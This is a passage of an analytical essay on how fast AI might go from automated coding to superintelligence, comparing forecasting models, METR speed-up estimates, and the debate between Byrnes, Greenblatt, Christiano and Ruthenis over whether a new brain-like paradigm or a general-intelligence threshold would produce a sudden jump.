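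The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path from today's systems to superintelligence into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace all of the company's human researchers. The third leads to superintelligence. The forecasters define this as AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

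The central equations are:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

research effort = research taste × rate of experiments

Research taste is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In the model, a researcher in the top 0.1% has 3.7 times the taste of a median one, and AI's taste rises steadily with effective compute. The rate of experiments depends on both coding labour and computing power, so each additional coder helps less. Research effort then improves software by the same rule as in Davidson's model.

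Once coding eventually stops being the main constraint, takeoff can speed itself up without more chips only if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, which means taste has to double more than β times for each doubling of effective compute. The project calls this a taste-only singularity. It doesn't happen with Eli Lifland's median settings, under which each doubling of the speed of research would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only factor. But Lifland's settings are ranges, and in 38% of simulations the doublings got faster. In 17%, each took less than 0.7 times as long as the last.

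These settings gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and 43% within three. Lifland raised those figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model omits the automation of chip-making and the wider economy. All abilities in the model rise smoothly, and the three milestones are only convenient points on the curves. Even so, its simulated takeoffs range from ones that take months to slow ones that depend on building more chips.

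| Model | What it measures | Result | Threshold in general intelligence? | Agency overhang? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | median 3 years | No | No |
| Davidson and Houlden | Progress after AI research is automatic | 60% chance of over 3 years' progress in under a year | No | No |
| AI Futures, December 2025 | Automated Coder to superintelligence | 26% under a year, 43% under three | No | No |

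Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, suspected that takeoff will be extremely fast if AI takes longer to arrive. He expected an overhang, because so much computing power will have accumulated by then and the first methods to succeed will probably use it inefficiently. The model instead implies that faster takeoffs tend to come with earlier dates, because whatever makes AI good at research speeds up both the takeoff and the progress leading to it. On this point, Ruthenis's argument matches Kokotajlo's suspicion.

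METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also predicts large changes without a threshold, using a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. In most of its simulations, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035, without requiring AI to do all the coding or to have better research taste than people.

### How the forecasts changed in 2026

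*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) revised the model in August 2026. By then, its forecasters preferred to predict the arrival of the Automated Coder from how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. They also began to simulate the leading AI system's training run. This added a delay, since an algorithmic discovery has little effect until someone trains a system with it, and made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

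From METR's November assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The forecasters now all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold estimate, the median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. A toy model by Davidson put superintelligence about a year away, if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

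This is a large revision to base mainly on one estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's figure for the overall speed-up at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Still, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

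If the higher estimates are right, feedback is now strong enough to produce a fast takeoff with existing kinds of AI. The case for a fast takeoff would then depend less on Ruthenis's threshold, though the threshold would be no more likely to exist.

### Whether general intelligence would add a stronger loop

Ruthenis's argument also includes a feedback loop, in which a system past the threshold keeps building new concepts from its earlier ones. In 2023 Rohin Shah doubted that this loop would be much stronger than existing ones, such as better AI helping researchers build better AI. He also noted that he and Ruthenis were now discussing a sudden change in the rate of progress rather than a jump in ability, though a large enough change would have many of the same consequences.

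Ruthenis replied that the existing loops are limited by how fast experiments can be run, while the new one would be limited only by how fast the AI can think. Existing scientific data may be enough to determine many undiscovered results, such as new laws of physics, kinds of engineering or ways to manipulate people. If all experiments stopped today, scientists could still work out some of these results eventually, and a superintelligence could do it much faster. As evidence, Ruthenis cited protein folding, where AI found a better way to predict protein shapes than any that people had devised by hand.

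The protein case shows that existing data can contain far more information than people have extracted from it. But the AI learned from many thousands of protein shapes that biologists had spent decades determining by experiment. Other sciences may not have such a complete record. Some questions in physics remain open because several theories fit every measurement so far, and we can't tell which is right by reasoning alone.

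Mathematics is a better test, because nearly all of its results follow from what mathematicians already accept. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes AI systems resolving hundreds of important questions, largely by persisting and by connecting ideas from different fields. One was a Millennium Prize problem, which took 88 hours. This strongly supports Ruthenis's claim that a great many results could already have been found.

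It also weakens Ruthenis's use of that claim. These systems are language models, which on Ruthenis's account have no general intelligence. If they can extract so much from existing knowledge, this kind of rapid discovery can happen before the threshold. Ruthenis could answer that the results are mostly solutions to problems people had already posed, and that inventing new fields would be a different matter. Patel grants that AI has shown little sign of inventing new fields, but thinks this matters less for AI research than for mathematics. An AI company wants methods that make training cheaper or models better, even if they come without new theory.

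Patel gives the transformer as an example. It appeared in 2017, but the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas. An AI that systematically tried combining existing ideas might find many improvements of this size. This would be a strong feedback loop, and it would use the same abilities that solved the mathematical problems. Shah's objection therefore looks stronger now than it did in 2023, because the old loop has turned out to be capable of much of what Ruthenis expected from the new one.

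AI Impacts has a more general doubt about both. Feedback loops are common, but they very rarely run fast enough or far enough to dominate everything else, so we need a particular reason to expect that this one will. METR's measurements give us some reason, but they cover a short period in which AI may have made the easiest gains first.

### Experiments, chips and deployment

The simplest limit on any research loop is the work that AI hasn't sped up. If writing code takes half of a research team's time, and AI makes it instantaneous, research goes only twice as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to eliminate nine-tenths of the time it takes. Experiments are the hardest part to speed up, because they need computing power that companies also want for training models and serving customers.

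Wiblin finds evidence for this brake in Anthropic's history. Its research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without a radical increase in the speed of research, which suggests that labour wasn't the main constraint. Problems also get harder as researchers solve the easy ones. One AI researcher told Wiblin that some doctoral work that took a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon, but that such improvements in tools had only kept the field's progress roughly steady.

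The release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 shows how hard it is to tell feedback from other causes. On Anthropic's internal index, the model represented about six months of progress in three. Over the next two months, progress returned to roughly its earlier pace, although Anthropic's staff were using the new model in their research. In July, Wiblin explained the jump by saying that Mythos was simply a very large model, perhaps five times the size of its predecessor, and had arrived ahead of the usual schedule. By contrast, according to Mowshowitz, METR concluded in a later assessment that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. However, because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't check how firmly METR's evidence supports this.

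Chip supply would slow a takeoff more gradually. According to Wiblin, the world's computing power for AI was tripling each year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips was growing by only about 20%. Demand had risen so fast that renting a chip from 2022 cost 50% more in July 2026 than it had the previous December. An AI that designs better chips still has to wait for factories to make them. Chip supply also limits how many copies of an AI can run, and Shah doubted that the first slightly superhuman systems would have enough computing power to overwhelm everyone else by sheer numbers.

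These brakes slow feedback and the years of growth that follow a threshold without an overhang. They have much less effect on an overhang, because its resources are already in place. A bottleneck in research could therefore rule out an intelligence explosion and still leave the jump possible, which is the best reason to keep Ruthenis's argument separate from the usual case for an explosion. The small effect on an overhang is also why Byrnes can expect a new kind of AI to go from modest ability to superintelligence in zero to two years without relying on a long series of research breakthroughs.

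Deployment adds a further delay between AI gaining an ability in the laboratory and that ability having an effect outside, because it takes time to build robots and factories, get permits and persuade customers. Some skills may also depend on feedback from the real world. An AI manages a café in Stockholm, where the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months while the AI ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. If AI has to learn management from such results, it can't learn faster than they arrive. A system with general intelligence in Ruthenis's sense would need far less of this practice, so how much the need for feedback slows takeoff depends on whether the threshold exists.

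Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress than the AI Futures forecasters. In a November 2026 discussion with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil used the term for a loop that runs for many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of chips and might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

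That median is a date, not a duration, so it is compatible with a takeoff that starts late and then goes quickly. Erdil is doubtful mainly because the evidence doesn't yet show that better AI could get so much more progress out of the same computing power and data. Kokotajlo expects AI to automate its own research first, and thinks that weaknesses such as needing too much data will disappear as progress accelerates. They disagree about how strong the feedback is, and neither forecast involves a binary threshold.

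## Whether the threshold lies in a kind of AI not yet invented

The published takeoff models extrapolate from the kinds of AI that exist now, and Byrnes thinks this is a mistake. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he predicts that LLMs will never become superintelligent. He expects a different *paradigm*, or basic way of building and training AI, to get there very suddenly after someone discovers it. The new AI would learn roughly as a human brain does. He thinks that over 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance expect LLMs to lead smoothly to superintelligence, and that many of them plan as if no new paradigm were coming even when they agree that one is possible.

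### What Byrnes expects

Byrnes's example of something AI can't yet do is to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. A commenter pointed out that hardly any humans could do this either. Byrnes replied that he meant it as a reminder of how much more capable AI could become, not as a definition of general intelligence. Groups of people have built companies and gone to the moon without a more intelligent species assigning tasks and keeping the project on track, but he thinks AI systems still need people to do this.

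Byrnes also thinks that nobody will need to do research to adapt AI to a new job. Economists expect people to do that research, and many AI researchers expect other AIs to do it. He compares the AI to a person operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot, who gets the hang of it within a few hours without a research project. One commenter thought this difference hardly mattered as long as AIs could train themselves for new jobs quickly and cheaply. Byrnes answered that they often couldn't. To prepare an LLM to run a restaurant, developers might collect the emails and files of many successful owners, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. That could be slow, and the right data might not exist.

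Early in 2026, Byrnes said he should never have predicted that LLMs would "plateau", since even chess engines keep getting better at chess. He conceded that LLMs had become more powerful than he would have guessed, and now says only that they will always be weaker than a brain in certain respects. The main one is that they can't build up new knowledge indefinitely. An LLM could think for a while, write down its conclusions and train on them, but Byrnes expects it would lock in its mistakes and eventually get worse. This claim is clearer than the plateau prediction, but impressive new LLMs are weaker evidence against it.

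His estimates for the new paradigm are as follows.

| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Wait until it arrives, counting from 2025 | probably 5 to 25 years |
| Computing power to train it to human level | about a thousandth of GPT-4's |
| Length of that training | a couple of weeks |
| Research needed to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time that research takes | 0 to 2 years |

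Thirty person-years is a team of 15 working for two years. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the same stretch takes millions of person-years of research. At the low end of Byrnes's range, a single training run passes both milestones, perhaps within the same week. The resulting system might still need to spend a day reading and trying out code to learn a subject such as cryptocurrency, but by the end of the day it would understand the subject better than any human expert.

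He thinks one gaming graphics card would be enough for training but might take many months, so he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips. These guesses are roughly consistent. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². If each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, ten would need nearly seven weeks, roughly three times as long as he supposes.

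Byrnes's scenario does not require AI to improve itself. In terms of Bostrom's relation, most people who expect a fast takeoff think recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI will increase research effort even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low throughout the relevant range of capabilities, so a small team can get through it with ordinary effort. The system would become good at AI research somewhere along the way, which would make an already short takeoff slightly shorter.

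### A surplus of chips and brain research

The overhang in Ruthenis's argument includes everything a network has already learned. Byrnes's AI would start from random settings and do its own learning, so it wouldn't need to inherit an LLM's knowledge. The overhang in Byrnes's argument is in computing power and neuroscience.

If Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² operations is enough, the training run for GPT-6 Astra was about 47,000 times larger than necessary. At 4.3-fold growth a year, that is 7.4 years of scaling, compared with 4.7 years in the most favourable case considered earlier. But estimates of what a brain needs are very uncertain. Cannell's range for the first 32 years of a human life is 50 to 5,000 times higher than Byrnes's figure. If Byrnes's figure is 100 times too low, the overhang is still 470-fold, or about four years of scaling, but if it is 5,000 times too low, the overhang is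 only about tenfold.

The other surplus is what he calls a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers describing the brain in great detail. He expects these papers to help researchers add any tricks they are still missing once they understand in outline how the brain works things out. This argument is less convincing. By his own account, dozens of theories about the layers of the cortex contradict each other, and none has led to a simulation with practical uses. Without the right theory, neuroscientists may not have measured what an engineer would want to know. The papers could also help people find the core idea gradually, leaving less of the surplus to use once they found it.

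Byrnes's argument also differs from Ruthenis's in that it doesn't require general intelligence to be binary. A brain-like algorithm could exist for years in a feeble form, as long as it remained less useful than an LLM until it was nearly finished. The steady progress of LLM agents since 2024 is not evidence for or against his argument. It suggests that developers have been gradually using up the surplus knowledge in LLMs, but the surplus Byrnes describes consists of things that training an LLM doesn't use up. His case therefore depends on arguments about how a new technology would develop.

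### Why it would become useful so late

LLMs were useful early because they quickly learn much of what people can do by imitating human text, but Byrnes thinks that imitation can't take them far beyond what people already know. By contrast, a person who hears a baffling remark tries to work out what it means instead of repeating it in similar situations. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical language without having one to imitate.

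A brain-like AI would start from nothing, and it would attract little attention and earn little money until it could use language and do intellectual work that LLMs can't. Any obstacle to superintelligence that Byrnes can think of would also stop an AI from getting that far. He therefore expects the long, difficult part of the research to happen in obscurity. By the time the method impressed anyone, it would be almost finished, and superintelligence might well arrive while developers were still testing the method.

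He compares this with AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017 that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Byrnes says it took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to make it far better than any human.

Ryan Greenblatt, who argues for a slower takeoff in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, looked at the records of AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it rose from about the level of the world's thousandth-best Go player to somewhat above the best, while the total computing power used grew less than threefold. But Greenblatt warns that comparing moments within one run can make progress look misleadingly fast. A bigger version of the program, which ended up stronger, seems to have needed more computing power to reach the same two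 levels. Chess and Go programs also took many years to improve from the level of ordinary human players to that of the best.

Go is unusually easy to learn alone because a computer can play millions of games with exact rules and a clear winner. No such simulator exists for running a company. The difference makes AlphaZero weaker evidence about how fast a brain-like AI would pass through the human range, although Byrnes could correctly reply that people learn to run companies without a simulator.

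Much also depends on his starting point, which is when the new AI can do important things that LLMs can't. That bar rises as LLMs improve. An AI that could do important things the LLMs of 2023 couldn't might still have been far from superintelligence, but one that surpasses LLMs able to do a week of skilled work and solve famous problems in mathematics must already be very capable. So the better LLMs get, the more plausible it is that little research separates such an AI from superintelligence. But the jump above the best existing AI also gets smaller, and so does the shock to a world already living with very capable LLMs.

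### Whether someone would have found it already

Christiano's objection to any theory of this kind is that if a simple method were worth so much, people would already have found a worse version of it and started making money from it. He gave two reasons in the 2021 discussion he published with colleagues. New technology nearly always takes a lot of work before it has a big effect, and the bigger the reward, the more people are already doing that work. The Wright brothers had few competitors because the first aeroplanes were almost worthless, and by the time flight was important it was an industry. Christiano thinks that in a field as large as machine learning, the remaining ideas usually take a great deal of effort to turn into a large improvement.

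Bensinger replied that no law of physics makes the first version of something weak. The first nuclear weapon took a huge project because it needed rare materials and large factories. If physics had made bombs easy to build but hard to think of, one person might have invented them in private, much as Andrew Wiles worked mostly alone for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem. Bensinger argued that the power of the first general AI depends on how general intelligence works, and didn't see how the history of telescopes and steam engines could help predict that. Shah disagreed, arguing that if immediate impact is extremely rare across many fields, there is probably a reason, and we should expect that reason to apply to AI until we learn otherwise.

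Shah's approach seems a better starting point, since nobody understands general intelligence well enough to reason from the details. The next step is to find out how rare such jumps have been. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) measures each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If someone now reaches 800, the record has risen by 200 units, or 100 years' worth of progress, in five years, so the jump came 95 years early.

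The researchers found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of the 38 trends they examined. Twelve trends had a jump of at least a century that also broke clearly with what came before. Ten events, including the six below, caused all of these large, clear jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
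| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military load across | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military load across | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

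These numbers overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers chose trends in which they expected to find them. Even so, a trend had only about a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump in any given year, or 1% in a decade. That average includes some very long periods in which little happened. Such jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend, a small but not negligible share.

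The investigation also covered two trends in AI. Chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 had no jump equal to ten or more years of progress. Image recognition also had no jump that large when AlexNet, the program that started the modern boom in neural networks, won a major competition in 2012, although only two earlier years of results were available for comparison. AlexNet is probably the best recent example of a paradigm taking over part of AI, so the modest size of its jump is some evidence against Byrnes's view.

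The causes of the jumps are more helpful to him. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years before they affected the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't compete until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, much the same as a fast ocean liner of 1909. When a plane crossed in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Missiles had a similar effect, because a missile that flies unpowered for most of its journey can only reach another continent if it is already going extremely fast.

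This is close to what Byrnes predicts. A new kind of AI could improve for years without breaking any record set by LLMs, then pass them by a wide margin. But people could see aeroplanes improving from 1903 on. As Grace points out about missiles, anyone who compared the two trends could have predicted the jump. Someone worried about brain-like AI could likewise track how well such systems do on small problems, instead of waiting for them to beat LLMs.

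Other jumps are less relevant. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship mainly because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, wanted to build it, and it lost money for years. Nuclear weapons needed new physics, a critical mass and a project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. They are a good precedent for an abrupt jump, but a poor one for a small team making such a jump.

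Byrnes lists some breakthroughs that people could apparently have made much earlier, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, and the 2025 "torpedo" baseball bat, which is thickest closer to the hands. He also argues that even a large reward may not produce a quick solution. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, which carried a $1 million prize and was still unproved when he wrote, though AI proved it in November 2026. Nuclear chain reactions arguably belong on the list too. They first required advances in physics, but he suggests that AI may also require some understanding that people don't yet have.

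These examples show that simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, but none shows a simple idea producing an immediate and enormous gain in a field where thousands of well-funded people were already looking. Wheeled suitcases were only somewhat better than ordinary ones, and Bitcoin took years to become valuable. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the idea that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. People have invented many simple things, and large jumps have remained rare. Byrnes therefore needs a reason to think that intelligence is exceptional even among simple inventions, and the reason he gives is the human cortex. As the evidence from evolution showed, the cortex makes it plausible that a powerful learning method can be simple, but it provides little evidence about whether LLMs already have something equivalent.

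### Naming the bottleneck

Byrnes asks people who expect a gradual takeoff what would make it gradual. An AI can have advantages over a brain in size, speed and the ability to copy itself. Christiano might say that developers will use these advantages early to make up for weaknesses elsewhere, so the advantages won't all arrive when AI reaches human level. Byrnes agrees that this could be true of any one ingredient, but argues that some other ingredient must then be holding the system back. That ingredient would have to let the AI do things that are clearly on the way to general intelligence, yet keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of an ingredient that fits this description.

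Greenblatt suggested that the first versions of a brain-like method might be inefficient. They might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a human lifetime of learning to match the best human experts, while already being better than people at some tasks. Closing that gap would take time, so Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

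Byrnes answers that researchers will make the method efficient early, while still working with small models, because nobody would run a training job for a year if a few months of engineering could make it far shorter. This is reasonable for a small team, but a company with a huge data centre can get a result sooner by running a wasteful version at large scale. The surplus of chips that makes Byrnes's jump so large would therefore also let people see the method working before it was finished.

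Greenblatt's other figures help estimate how much this matters. In Go, each tenfold increase in computing power improved AlphaZero by roughly two to four standard deviations, a measure of the spread in skill among human players. (About one player in 44 is two or more standard deviations above average.) Greenblatt puts a skilled player at two standard deviations above the middle and a strongly superhuman one at 7.5, a difference of 5.5. For AI in general, Greenblatt expects smaller gains, of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase near the top of the human range.

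If the largest cluster has the 47,000-fold surplus implied by Byrnes's figures, and an inefficient first version uses up a factor of 1,000, a surplus of about 47-fold remains. The last column shows the further wait if effective compute then grows tenfold a year.

| Gain for each tenfold increase | Compute to go from skilled to strongly superhuman | Wait with 47-fold in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24-fold | none |
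| 2 standard deviations | 560-fold | about 1 year |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000-fold | about 3 years |

Without the 1,000-fold inefficiency, the surplus would cover all three cases with no wait. The numbers are rough, and general ability may not behave like skill at Go. Still, efficiency seems a serious candidate for the bottleneck that Byrnes asked for, and it could turn a jump into a takeoff of one to three years, which is not far from his own upper limit of two years. Greenblatt expects between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade.

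Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core would make AI quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the essentials of a modern LLM, yet getting from the basic idea to current systems took years of work. Another commenter argued from evolution, which works through small changes that each have to be useful. If the brain's method consists of, say, 20 innovations, an AI with half of them should already be useful, and finding the others would be the bottleneck. One reply was that engineers who copy a finished machine don't follow the order in which it developed. People improved the steam engine step by step, but if you copy a modern one part by part, it may not run until you add the last part. Byrnes replied instead that a half-finished brain might well be useful, but it has to beat LLMs before anyone notices.

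Greenblatt thinks developers would combine an early version of the new method with an LLM, or train it on vast amounts of human text, and so get useful results sooner. Byrnes is sceptical. He expects that if someone's brain had a module that made her automatically repeat whatever she heard in each situation, it would get in the way of her understanding. He also thinks AI researchers already know about every part of the brain that would help an LLM, apart from the cortex.

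The history of Go supports Greenblatt's view here. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world-class professional in a match, learned first by imitating human games and then by playing itself. It beat Lee Sedol in 2016, a year before AlphaGo Zero became stronger still without using human games. The program that combined imitation with self-play therefore came first, and everyone could see it progress through the human range. Byrnes suggested that LLMs might stand to the new paradigm as earlier Go programs stood to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that, on this analogy, LLMs would do a large share of human work before a new paradigm overtook them, and that overtaking them would take a year or two and vast computing resources, rather than a few people with a gaming card.

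### How much a new method improves after its discovery

Greenblatt's comment led Byrnes to ask how much LLM algorithms had improved since people first used them. If a basic method keeps getting more efficient for many years, a new paradigm probably would too, and takeoff would be slower. There would be less to delay takeoff if researchers got close to the limit of the method's efficiency soon after finding it.

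Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, concludes that the second description is more accurate. He estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm itself have increased training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the gain from adopting the transformer. Epoch AI had estimated that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, which would make training about 4,000 times as efficient over the same eight years.

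Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy. It matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might come from a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering that makes better use of the chips, and 8 for better training data. He chose these factors to show that his account is possible, so they don't confirm it.

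He relies heavily on Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations from that period on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the remainder seems to come from a few innovations whose advantage grows with scale, chiefly the transformer. The research group, MIT FutureTech, explains in its summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, that what looks like a stream of better algorithms may largely be the effect of building bigger models.

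A method whose advantage grows with scale can look only slightly better in a small experiment. The transformer's advantage emerged over several years because companies had to build larger data centres to exploit it. Those data centres now exist, so if the next method's advantage also grows with scale, moving it from a small experiment to a modern cluster could bring several years' worth of that advantage at once. This possibility supports Byrnes's argument more than the slow rate of improvement does.

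But Byrnes's estimate leaves out much of what made LLMs useful. A commenter on an earlier version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objected that reinforcement learning should count as an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model do what previously took a much larger one. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) counts such methods and reaches a much higher estimate, that the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. Since takeoff is about what AI can do, this broader measure seems more relevant than the compute needed to predict text. It also suggests that a basic method can keep yielding large gains long after its discovery.

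Byrnes gives two reasons why the new paradigm would differ from LLMs. It wouldn't depend on enormous training datasets, and it would need so little computing power that researchers could test ideas much faster. Both differences would remove some of the work that LLMs required, but they follow from his guesses about brain-like AI, so the history of LLMs can't confirm them. He doesn't consider the comparison with LLMs strong evidence for either side.

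### Starting where LLMs stop

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the common inference that powerful AI must be far away because AI needs a new paradigm. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the latest breakthrough came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than *x* years for the next one of that size is a/(a + x). There is therefore a 50% chance that the wait will be shorter than *a* years, and a 25% chance that it will be shorter than a third of that.

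| Size of breakthrough needed | Years since the last one | Even chance within | 25% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 9 | 9 years | 3 years |
| As big as deep learning | 16 | 16 years | about 5 years |

These results overlap with Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years. The rule is crude, and its answer depends on which events count as breakthroughs, but Alexander thinks the real wait will probably be shorter because far more people now work on AI, and AI has started to help them. Byrnes expects LLMs to be only convenient tools for finding the new paradigm, like a good search engine. That seems to underestimate them, since AI noticeably sped up research at leading companies over the past year. If LLMs do help find the new paradigm, it will come sooner, but this wouldn't change the speed of takeoff afterwards.

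Alexander doesn't expect a new paradigm to cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities, though he agrees with Byrnes that the computing power is ready. Companies spent most of the five years between the invention of the transformer and the release of ChatGPT scaling up, whereas a company that found a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. But Alexander thinks the leading companies won't risk much on alternatives as long as LLMs keep improving with scale. If LLMs stall, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try existing proposals, after which progress will resume where LLMs left off, at about the same rate.

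Past paradigms often took over in this way, but the argument assumes that companies will adopt the new method when it is about as good as the old one. If they neglect it until LLMs stall, they may first try it at full scale when its surplus of computing power is largest, and it could then overshoot the old trend. Early investment would make this less likely. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a report from the AI news site Transformer, describes researchers putting billions into alternatives to LLMs, including systems that learn a model of the world and systems trained purely by reinforcement learning. The more of this money goes into large training runs, the more likely a clumsy version of any successful method will appear first.

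The size of those first successful runs also affects what governments could do. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known, and monitoring the largest data centres would be only slightly useful. If Greenblatt is right, the first impressive versions will need a cluster large enough for governments to find, and governments will have a year or more to act before the method works on a gaming card.

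## Whether current AI systems are already past the threshold

The case for a sharp takeoff, whether through LLMs or a new paradigm, assumes that today's AI lacks general intelligence. If LLMs already have it, at least one of Ruthenis's other premises must also be wrong, because no AI has gone from weak to strongly superhuman within a few steps of training. There may have been no sharp threshold, or LLMs may have crossed it without turning their surplus of knowledge into ability all at once. Either way, the argument would fail for LLMs.

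It is hard to tell whether current AI systems are past the threshold because, as Ruthenis conceded in 2023, a weak general intelligence and a vast store of learned skills look alike from outside. An LLM that writes a good plan for an unusual business might have worked it out from the facts, or it might have blended parts of plans in its training text. The more text it was trained on, the harder it is to find a question that distinguishes the two explanations. The answer also depends on where the threshold lies, since neural networks would have passed it decades ago if it were as low as cfoster0 suspected.

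### Ruthenis's four scenarios

In 2025 Ruthenis sorted the possibilities into four scenarios, whose names come from a comparison with sleepwalking. Ruthenis thought that LLMs respond to a blend of similar problems from their training rather than to the problem in front of them.

| Scenario | LLMs | What follows | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already awake | Have general intelligence now | Steady progress to superintelligence | 5% |
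| Impending awakening | Will soon gain it | Steady progress, then a jump | 10% |
| Sleepwalking singularity | Never gain it, but can automate their own improvement | Fast progress to a strange, very capable endpoint | 5% |
| Dead to the world | Can do neither | Useful tools that still depend on people | 80% |

The 80% also covers cases in which LLMs do automate their own improvement but it leads to little.

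Only the "impending awakening" scenario, in which general intelligence forms inside a trained LLM, matches the original argument. Ruthenis found it worryingly plausible, but less so with each larger model that didn't develop general intelligence. If LLMs already had general intelligence, Ruthenis expected progress to follow Greenblatt's forecast at the time, which gave a 15% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 and 45% by the start of 2033. If LLMs could never develop it, the danger would come from a new paradigm, which Ruthenis expected someone to find within about ten years.

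Ruthenis treated failures on easy questions as important evidence. LLMs had miscounted the r's in "strawberry" and given wrong answers to altered versions of a familiar riddle about a surgeon. People need a minute or two for such questions, so a model with a time horizon of hours ought to get them right. The next model often got a particular question right, but similar failures kept appearing, and asking a model to reconsider often didn't help. If the whole class of failures stopped abruptly, Ruthenis would take it as a sign that the network had begun to work in a new way. Ruthenis also looked for innovation and thought no LLM had shown any yet.

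Automating formal mathematics, by contrast, was compatible with all four scenarios. People can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, so a hard theorem may force them to invent a concept that organises the problem. An LLM can work with far more at once and may draw on an obscure result that fits, so it might prove the same theorem without inventing a new concept. Ruthenis wrote this before the breakthroughs of 2026, so the argument wasn't devised to explain them away.

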